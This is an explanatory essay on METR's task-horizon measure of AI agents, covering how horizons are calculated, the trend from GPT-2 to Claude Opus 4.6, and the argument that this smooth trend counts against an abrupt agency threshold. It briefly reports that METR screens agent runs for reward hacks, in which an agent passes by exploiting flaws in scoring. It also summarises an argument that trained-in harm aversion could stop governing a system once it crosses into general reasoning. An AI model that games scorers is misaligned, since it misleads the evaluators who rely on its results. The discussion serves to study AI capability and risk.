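# Does smooth growth in AI agents' task horizons count against an agency threshold?

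## The trend, the threshold claim, and the argument between them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. A program called the scaffold gives the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and returns the result of each action until the model submits an answer or runs out of budget. Since March 2025, the best-known measure of what agents can do has been the task horizon, which is based on the length of the tasks they complete, measured by the time a skilled human needs to do them.

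Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, established how long skilled people take to do each one, and ran models released from 2019 onwards on the same set. One of the shortest tasks, which takes a person 3 seconds, is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script. One of the long ones, which takes a person eight hours, is to speed up a program that tests trading decisions on past data. The agent must write custom code for a graphics processor, aiming for a thirtyfold gain without breaking anything the program already does.

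METR fits a curve to an agent's results to estimate its 50% horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that the agent has an even chance of completing. The 80% horizon uses an 80% chance instead and is four to six times shorter. GPT-2 (2019) had a 50% horizon of about 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time for the best models' horizon at about seven months, though press accounts such as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) now give about four.

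A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by how long it takes a person. It does not mean that an agent can run unattended for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. On METR's definition, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not one long task. Its typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Such work seems to require keeping a plan and correcting it, which is why people look for signs of agency in the horizon trend.

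The idea of grading AI by task length is older than METR's curve. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual ability. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023) proposed calling a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts who are given time t on most cognitive tasks. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at trivia and recognising objects, a one-hour AGI at exams and writing short articles, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup or making new scientific discoveries. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs and close to one-minute AGIs. His bar is much higher than METR's, which requires success only half the time on one particular set of tasks, so a model with a one-hour horizon is not necessarily a one-hour AGI.

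Ngo offered the scale as an alternative to thinking of AGI as a binary threshold. His reasons for expecting long tasks to be hard are all matters of degree: staying coherent over time is difficult even for humans, longer episodes take a model further from its training data, and training on them takes more computation and calendar time. When asked for a forecast in the comments, he guessed that t would increase tenfold every year and a half, but called the answer "very haphazard". That is a doubling about every five and a half months.

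### What a threshold would be

Thane Ruthenis (2023) took the opposite view in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, arguing that general intelligence is binary: "A system is either an AGI, or it isn't, with nothing in-between." On this view, crossing from one side to the other brings a "sharp discontinuity" in capabilities. Ruthenis associates these views with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and John Wentworth, three researchers who are pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, but warns that they may not accept the framing.

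Ruthenis thinks agency is central to what lies beyond the threshold. The post describes general intelligence as, among other things, the ability to adapt immediately to changes in the environment while still pursuing a goal, and as autonomy, the ability to stay on track across different settings without distraction. The goal can change, but Ruthenis argues that every step of general reasoning is a step towards some outcome, so goal pursuit and general intelligence are inseparable.

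Ruthenis defends the all-or-nothing claim by analogy with computing. A set of rules for handling data is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation, given enough memory and time, and a system that falls just short of this is qualitatively weaker. Ruthenis argues that the language models of 2023 had not crossed the corresponding line in cognition. A model told that a nonsense word equals −1 and asked for 3 plus that word will answer 2. Ruthenis takes this to be a new name inserted into an existing template, and thinks such models do everything this way, with an enormous stock of templates but no means of making new kinds.

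The jump would resemble grokking, in which a neural network's performance on unfamiliar examples improves sharply late in training. Ruthenis writes that training assembles the machinery piece by piece, and that it "snaps together" once it is complete. Observers without very good tools for inspecting the network would not notice the build-up before the jump.

Readers objected in the comments. One pointed out that Turing-completeness is a very low bar, which computers met decades ago, and that people have since combined computers with planning algorithms in many ways without a leap in quality. Ruthenis replied that Turing-completeness is only a prerequisite: general intelligence is a planning algorithm that can use any newly formed abstraction. Another commenter took an intermediate position, using the series a + ar + ar² + … as an illustration. Its sum is 2a when r is 0.5 and 10a when r is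 0.9, but it has no finite value when r is 1. A steady rise in one ingredient can therefore lead to an abrupt change in the result without a separate mechanism that switches on.

An agency threshold is a point at which separate skills such as planning and self-correction combine into sustained goal pursuit, and an agent's abilities change abruptly. This definition is somewhat narrower than Ruthenis's claim about general intelligence. Ruthenis wrote the post about two years before METR published its curve, so any prediction about task horizons drawn from the post is an inference.

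### The argument from the smooth curve

Set against METR's measurements, the threshold claim invites a short rebuttal:

1. If agents crossed an agency threshold, the horizon curve would show a break. (Believers in a threshold attack this step if they think that the change could happen where horizons do not register it.)
2. The curve has shown no such break between 2019 and late 2026. (People who read the recent speed-up, or one particular model, as a break attack this step.)
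3. So an agency threshold is unlikely. (Believers attack this step if they place the threshold in the future, where past data do not reach.)

Hardly anyone has argued the matter in print in exactly this form, and matching writers to steps takes some interpretation.

Ruthenis gives reasons both for and against expecting a threshold to show as a break. The post separates a "mechanistic" discontinuity, when the core of general intelligence first forms inside a system, from the visible one that follows. At first the new component might have little computation available, and the older heuristics might override it most of the time, so the system would behave much as before. The horizon curve would then show no break for a while. But Ruthenis also raises the possibility of an "agency overhang", in which models already have far more training and computation than general intelligence needs. The gap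 between the two discontinuities could then shrink to a few steps of a single training run, in which case a break in the curve should follow almost at once.

The premise that no break has occurred rests on the slope of the curve, which holds up well. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The estimates for individual models are much less certain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. With intervals this wide, the data can rule out only a large break. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the rest of the title that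 these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

Whether progress looks smooth also depends partly on the units used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally difficult for AI. Growth in the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

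Some people do see a break in the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) grants that public models alone could support a case for a step change at Anthropic's Claude Mythos. But he was always sceptical of that case, and he thinks the apparent step looks like a general acceleration once unreleased models are included. The evidence he discusses comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, so it bears on task horizons only indirectly.

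Even an undisputed break in the trend would not show what caused it. In 2023, one commenter under Ngo's post expected growth in t to start slowly and then accelerate, partly because AI systems would take over more and more of AI research. The commenter wanted to track the rate to guess how long was left before it "goes critical". That kind of acceleration doesn't require planning and self-correction to combine into something new at some point, so a person who rejects the agency threshold can accept it.

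The conclusion assumes that the curve's past is a guide to its future, and believers in a coming threshold dispute this. If the machinery of agency has no effect on performance until it is complete, we should expect a smooth record before then. The reply is that a long smooth record should still be some evidence against a coming threshold, and how much is a question of probability.

### Three versions of the claim

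In the stall-then-jump version, agents lack an ability that long tasks need, so the curve should flatten at the task length where that ability becomes indispensable and jump once agents gain it. Steven Byrnes made a claim close to the first half of this in reply to Ngo. He wrote that summarising a 10,000-page book and doing a month of original research on a new kind of lidar (a laser range-finder) are both one-month tasks for a person. He expected AI to manage the summary fairly soon, but the research seemed to him "forever beyond LLMs" without new algorithmic breakthroughs. In his view, the research requires a person to build new concepts, while the summary requires hardly any. Byrnes did not predict that horizons would jump once the breakthroughs came. Ngo disagreed about the book. He thought that a good expert's summary would also explore a rich web of concepts, and that AI would take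 longer to match it.

On the jump-from-trend version, existing methods are enough to keep horizons growing, and the missing ability would add much more. The curve should follow its trend until the threshold and then jump, with no stall beforehand to warn of it. Ruthenis's account of grokking, in which language models become very capable on stored heuristics alone before the new machinery takes hold, fits this version best.

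In the unseen-change version, crossing the threshold changes the goals that agents pursue, or how coherently they pursue them, but the curve can continue exactly as before. Part of Ruthenis's post fits this version too. It argues that trained-in habits, such as an aversion to harming people, would lose direct control over a system's decisions once general reasoning took over, so good behaviour before the transition would not guarantee good behaviour after it. Ruthenis also expects a leap in capabilities, but someone could accept the claim about goals without the one about the leap, and a horizon chart would then not be evidence for or against their view.

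### Already passed, still ahead, or somewhere else

These versions also leave open where the threshold lies, so agents may have passed it already. The transition would then be somewhere in the existing curve, either too small to distinguish from noise or too slow to look like a break. Ruthenis considers a similar possibility, because nobody knows how to tell a weak general intelligence from an advanced system that lacks general intelligence. A defender of the smooth-curve argument can answer that crossing the threshold was supposed to cause an abrupt change, so a crossing with no visible effect on agents' abilities hardly fits the claim.

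If AI agents have not yet reached the threshold, the smooth record describes only systems below it. The dispute is then about whether we can infer future growth from past growth, and how many smooth doublings in task horizon we should expect to see if there is a threshold at some unknown task length.

Or the threshold may lie in something that the horizon does not measure. METR's tasks are self-contained and well-specified, and most are software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity tasks that a program can score. As of January 2026, none involved a back-and-forth with a human. Results so far look different for work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that, in the November 2026 update, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. An ability that matters mainly for such work could arrive suddenly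 while horizons on software tasks stayed on trend.

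## How a task horizon is calculated

METR fits a curve to all of an agent's successes and failures and calculates the agent's task horizon from that curve, so the agent may fail many tasks shorter than its horizon and complete some much longer ones.

### The tasks and the human times

The original 170 tasks came from three sources. Kwa and colleagues created 66, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), to measure models from before 2023. Each is a single step in a software developer's work and takes a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a varied set of tasks that take people from 1 minute to 30 hours. One nine-minute HCAST task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. The last seven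 came from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems in machine learning, each rated at eight hours.

To time the tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally got the same instructions and tools as the agents and worked as fast as they could. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated how long those tasks would take.

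A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took when they completed it successfully, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the paper's main authors estimated that ordinary averages would have made the task lengths about 25% longer.

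METR leaves out failed human attempts, which made up nearly half of the human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. If someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, so leaving these attempts out probably makes tasks look shorter than they are. The note's author defends the choice by saying that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, models' horizons rose by 28–47%. The doubling time hardly changed, as we would expect if the correction lengthens short and long tasks by a similar proportion.

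The times also depend on how well people know the project. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times did. A two-hour task in METR's sense is therefore one that takes a capable newcomer two hours, though someone who knows the code might need only a few minutes.

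### Running and scoring the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small development set, where staff choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the agent repeatedly on every task in a separate test set. The 2025 paper used about eight runs per task, and METR later used six. Each run has limits on time and on how much text the model can process.

Staff then look for reward hacks, in which an agent passes by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. They also check whether the model had enough budget to finish. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

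METR counts every run as a success or a failure. Many tasks have only those two outcomes. For tasks that produce a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance, and a run that gets most of the way there still counts as a failure. For HCAST, the pass mark is the target that the human contractors were trying to reach. For RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

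METR gives less weight to tasks that are variants of one another, so that one large family of tasks does not dominate the result. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Nine related tasks therefore together count as much as three unrelated ones.

### The success curve

METR now has a length and a success rate for every task, and it fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each agent's results. With task lengths counted in doublings, the formula is:

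p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, p(t) is the agent's chance of completing it, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b is the steepness of the curve. METR estimates h and b separately for each agent.

The difference log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the difference is 0, exp(0) is 1, and the chance of success is 1/2. The role of b is easier to see in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Rearranging the formula gives:

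p / (1 − p) = exp(b(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Each doubling of the task's length therefore divides the odds of success by e^b. Counting in doublings makes sense because the tasks range from about a second to 30 hours. It also suits the data. When Kwa and colleagues regressed models' average success rate on the logarithm of human time, R² was about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

The 80% horizon follows from the same equation. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. If d is the number of doublings between the 80% horizon and the 50% horizon, then exp(b × d) = 4, so:

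d = ln 4 / b ≈ 1.39 / b

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on the steepness, b. If b stays about the same from one model to the next, the two horizons grow at about the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found nearly equal doubling times, 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon.

For example, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the original suite. The model's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long, or about 3.4 doublings, so b is 1.39 / 3.4, or about 0.4. Halving the length of a task therefore multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.5.

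The table compares this curve with two steeper ones that have the same 50% horizon. One has a steepness of 0.6, which is typical of the models in the 2025 paper, whose 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as their 50% horizons. The other has a steepness of 2 and is hypothetical.

| Task length | Success at b = 0.4 (Opus 4.5) | Success at b = 0.6 | Success at b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 83% | 92% | over 99% |
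| 72 minutes | 69% | 77% | 98% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 19 hours | 31% | 23% | 2% |
| 80% horizon | 27 minutes | 58 minutes | 179 minutes |

The steeper the curve, the better task length predicts whether the agent succeeds. An agent with a steep curve completes nearly all tasks that are somewhat shorter than its horizon and almost none that are much longer. An agent with a flat curve fails a fair number of short tasks and completes a fair number of long ones.

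A curve can be flat because some tasks of a given length suit an agent much better than others, even if the agent is consistent on each task. METR looked at the results of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty at a given length therefore comes from differences between tasks.

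The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, and concluded that the model mainly stood out on longer tasks. This may be right, but both horizons are read from a single curve. METR fits that curve with only two numbers per agent, so results at one end affect its position at the other. According to the January note, a model's estimated 80% horizon can fall if the model gets better at tasks near its 20% horizon. Success on the long tasks flattens the curve, and the flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks, even if the model does them as well as before.

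The author would prefer a more flexible curve, but thought the suite had too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters. Fithian has since fitted one. The restriction matters for the stall-then-jump version of the threshold claim. Judging from the formula, a logistic curve cannot show a sharp drop in success at one task length. It would spread the failures over its whole length, so only the success rates on individual tasks would show where they began. The original data do contain one visible step, between the SWAA tasks of under a minute and the HCAST tasks of over a minute, but it is weak evidence of a missing ability because the task set changes at the same point.

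### From one model to a trend

METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a random sample from the existing results, fits the curve again and records the horizon. Some tasks appear in a sample more than once and others not at all. METR repeats these steps 10,000 times, resampling task families, then tasks, then individual runs. The 95% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the recorded horizons.

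For the strongest models, the top of the interval is much further from the estimate than the bottom, because METR needs tasks that an agent usually fails to set an upper limit on its horizon, and it has few of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of 12 hours and an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The width of that interval left it unclear whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real.

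To get the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope is more reliable than any single horizon because the horizons share errors. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the line moves up without getting steeper. The horizons also cover a wide range, so an error in one has little effect on the slope. In the January note, the author says the slope barely changes whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. The same author sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

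### How the suite changed

In January 2026, METR replaced the original suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, an agent could easily cheat, or the scoring contained errors. METR reports the following figures for the two versions:

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
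| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| Opus 4.5, 50% horizon | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| 95% interval | 110 to 1,268 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

The added long tasks made the interval for Opus 4.5 much narrower. They also changed the trend. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. With lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR also changed the software it uses to run the agents, but it attributes most of the change in results to the tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

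Changing the set of tasks can make recent growth look noticeably faster, even when the models are the same. Anyone looking for a break in the curve therefore has to check that it does not coincide with a change of tasks.

Another weakness is that METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. If its estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025, a point the January note credits to a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Such an error would be more serious than the shared errors described above, because it would affect the newest models most and could change the shape of the growth curve.

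Models soon became too capable for this suite as well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks used in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and that METR needed to build much longer ones. In May 2026, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some are also more open-ended, according to Newsroom America. Models had to design evaluations and score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. It is harder to define success on such work than to check whether a program runs. The update also focuses on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. A horizon that includes these tasks would measure a broader set of abilities than the 2025 horizons,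 so comparisons between them need care.

### What the number does not mean

According to the January note, a task horizon is the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long an agent can work unattended. Labour is serial when later steps depend on earlier ones. The formula does not include the time the agent takes. An agent tends to finish sooner than a person, partly because it can often write in one go code that a person would build up through trial and error, but it might also run all night and fail a task that takes a person ten minutes.

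A five-hour horizon also doesn't mean that people can hand over every job that takes less than five hours. Some work is worth automating only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to detect. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that people can automate. Even if an agent needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated, and each may take a person longer to fix.

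METR does not report horizons for 99% reliability, and the formula can give them only by extrapolating the fitted curve. A 99% chance of success means odds of 99 to 1, so Opus 4.5's 99% horizon would be roughly seven seconds, which is ln 99 / 0.4, or about 11 doublings, below its 50% horizon. The note's author estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 98% of the time, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

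Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. The author estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with about two hours for software tasks on the original suite. The method may not work at all for some collections of tasks. OpenAI found no correlation between models' success and the price of the job on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. The author does not know why, since price should roughly reflect the hours of work involved.

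METR's choice of tasks may also affect the result. It mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within one or two years, which could bias the result for or against models in ways that are hard to detect. AI companies also train their models extensively on work that a program can score, so models may do better on METR's tasks than on ordinary work of the same length. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that many of the tasks are too unrealistic to support the conclusions people draw from the chart.

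The meaning of very long horizons is unsettled, because most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon could mean that an agent can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job with no feedback. The note's author writes that "there is no right answer", because the suite had no tasks that involve exchanges with a human.

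## What the measurements show from 2019 to late 2026

METR estimates that the leading model's 50% horizon rose from about 2 seconds in February 2019 (GPT-2) to about 12 hours in February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6). That is roughly an 18,000-fold increase, or fourteen doublings in seven years.

The values for the first three models below come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reprints METR's early figures without intervals. The values from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 come from results METR published in January 2026. The Opus 4.6 estimate comes from a March note on how modelling choices affect the horizons (METR, 2026), and its interval comes from Lee.

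| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2.4 seconds | – | Original suite |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | May 2020 | 8.9 seconds | – | Original suite |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | – | Original suite |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes | Time Horizon 1.1 |
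| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | Time Horizon 1.1 |
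| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5 to 66 hours | Time Horizon 1.1, corrected fit |

These figures are not all directly comparable. METR did not run the three earliest models on the larger suite, partly because those models would have needed significant changes to the scaffold. The rows from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 share one set of tasks and are the best basis for comparing models, but they predate a correction that METR made on 3 March 2026.

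The correction removed a mistake in how METR fitted the success curve. The software should have chosen the horizon and steepness that best explained an agent's results, but it also penalized steepness, so every curve came out slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds on most of the suite, and a flatter curve can match those successes only if it crosses 50% at a longer task length. The mistake therefore lengthened strong models' horizons and tended to shorten weak models' horizons. Removing it cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. The effect on the trend is small, because horizons doubled about six and a half times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, and taking 20% off the last value removes only a third of a doubling.

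When METR repeated the original tasks on its new software for running agents, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes and the estimate for o3 fell from 94 to 78. Both changes are well within the confidence intervals, but they show how much an estimate can move when the model and the tasks stay the same.

The series is harder to continue after February 2026. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, in the same update as its warning about measurements above 16 hours. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models and uses a suite with much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, they found some capabilities still improving exponentially, and the summary describes no sudden jump. Because the tasks changed, results from the new suite belong in a separate series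 rather than in this table.

### Doubling times

The doubling time depends on where the period starts, and for recent years it also depends on the suite. These are METR's figures from January 2026, with 95% intervals where it gave them:

| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the 1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
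| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The two figures for the whole period are almost identical, partly because they share data. To cover the years before 2023, METR joined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new ones for later models. The joined series is slightly less straight on a logarithmic chart than the original.

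METR cautions against using the overlap between the two suites' intervals for models since 2023 to judge whether the difference between 165 and 131 days is noise. The intervals describe how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites share most of their tasks.

Other writers estimate the recent growth rate differently. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimates a doubling time of three and a half months, or about tenfold growth per year, based on the trends for 2024 and 2025 together (four months) and for 2025 alone (three months). In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Estimates for a single year are based on a handful of models, so one new release or a change of tasks can shift them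 by weeks.

Greenblatt also writes that, before the results came in, he had thought there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 138 minutes on the suite METR then used. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps, even though companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on scored tasks) and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

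### How closely models follow the line

A simple check is to start from one model and predict the next. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with a horizon of 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 followed 109 days later, on 24 November. With a doubling time of 131 days, the prediction for Opus 4.5 is:

214 × 2^(109/131) ≈ 381 minutes

METR measured 320 minutes, 16% less than predicted. Other doubling times fit the measurement too. A 197-day doubling time predicts 314 minutes, which is closer, and an 89-day one predicts about 500. All three predictions fall within the interval for Opus 4.5, 170 to 729 minutes, so a single step between two models is not enough to determine which rate is right.

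A longer run of models is more informative. The table below compares the horizons of seven models from the larger suite with a straight line fitted to the logarithms of those horizons. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 131 days, the same as METR's published rate for models since 2023.

| Model | Measured horizon | Horizon on the line | Measured ÷ line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 2.3 |
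| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.6 minutes | 5.4 minutes | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 67 minutes | 0.9 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 87 minutes | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 159 minutes | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 284 minutes | 1.1 |

The 2025 models are all within 40% of the line, but GPT-4o is at only a third of the line's value. GPT-4 is well above the line, the next three models are below it, and the last three are above it again. A bend in the trend would produce this pattern, but random scatter usually would not.

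Between March 2023 and May 2024, the measured horizon rose from 3.5 to 5 minutes, an increase of less than half. In the following nine months it grew twelvefold. A reanalysis called *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found the same change in pace when it included the older models, and describes it as a visible kink that a single smooth trend fits poorly. Its author thought that a line with a breakpoint around OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from late 2024, looked better than a straight line, but did not test the breakpoint.

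The curve can therefore fairly be called smooth over the seven years and fourteen doublings since 2019, but the growth included a slow year followed by a very fast one. That sequence partly resembles the stall-then-jump version of the threshold claim, although the fast growth was spread over several models and many months. The intervals for GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also wide enough that horizons may have grown more during the slow year than estimated. We cannot tell from the curve alone whether a new ability or a new training method caused growth to speed up.

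### Why the newest estimates are the least certain

By February 2026, METR was calling its enlarged suite "nearly saturated". The suite's tasks, about 230 in all, range from one second to 30 hours, so the few long ones that happen to be included strongly affect the strongest models' horizons. In the March note, METR ranks this as the most important source of uncertainty, often changing estimates by a factor of two in either direction. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have given Opus 4.6 a horizon of 8 or 20 hours instead of the 14.5 hours METR had first estimated.

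A few tasks can affect a model's measured horizon, as the research engineering tasks from RE-Bench show. Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. On three others, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. All the RE-Bench tasks are public, as are some of the others in the suite. When METR left out the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while other models' horizons generally changed by 5–10%.

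Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks. The high scores seemed legitimate to the note's author, who points out that Opus 4.6 does particularly well on optimisation problems, the kind RE-Bench contains. Still, the choice of tasks affects whether the model looks like a jump above the trend. Starting from the January estimate for Opus 4.5, the 131-day trend predicts a horizon of nearly 8 hours by early February 2026. The measured horizon for Opus 4.6 is about 50% above that prediction on the full suite and slightly below it on the private tasks.

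The shape of the success curve adds further uncertainty. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter. To test the effect, the note's author changed the Opus 4.6 data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This is strictly better than its real performance, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

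The author also tried eleven other ways of calculating a horizon from the same results. Some used curves that allow for rare failures on easy tasks, and others assumed no particular curve. Estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and two for the 80% horizon. To compare the methods, the author repeatedly left out one family of tasks and predicted a model's results on it from the rest. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model gave the best predictions. Estimating a separate steepness for each model, as METR does, apparently adds more noise than information.

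Errors in the task lengths also push the newest horizons up. The note estimates that 80% of individual human completion times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. With errors this large, many of the tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than recorded, so a model that completes them gets credit for longer tasks than it did.

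The author estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to a dataset with no noise. The result suggested that correcting for the noise might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but the author could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. A cruder test, which treated every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, lowered recent horizons by 10–15%.

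Most of these alternatives shorten the newest models' 50% horizons and have less effect on those of older models. If the alternatives are more accurate, the curve rises less steeply at the end than it does in METR's chart, and an apparent break in early 2026 could be partly due to how the horizons were measured.

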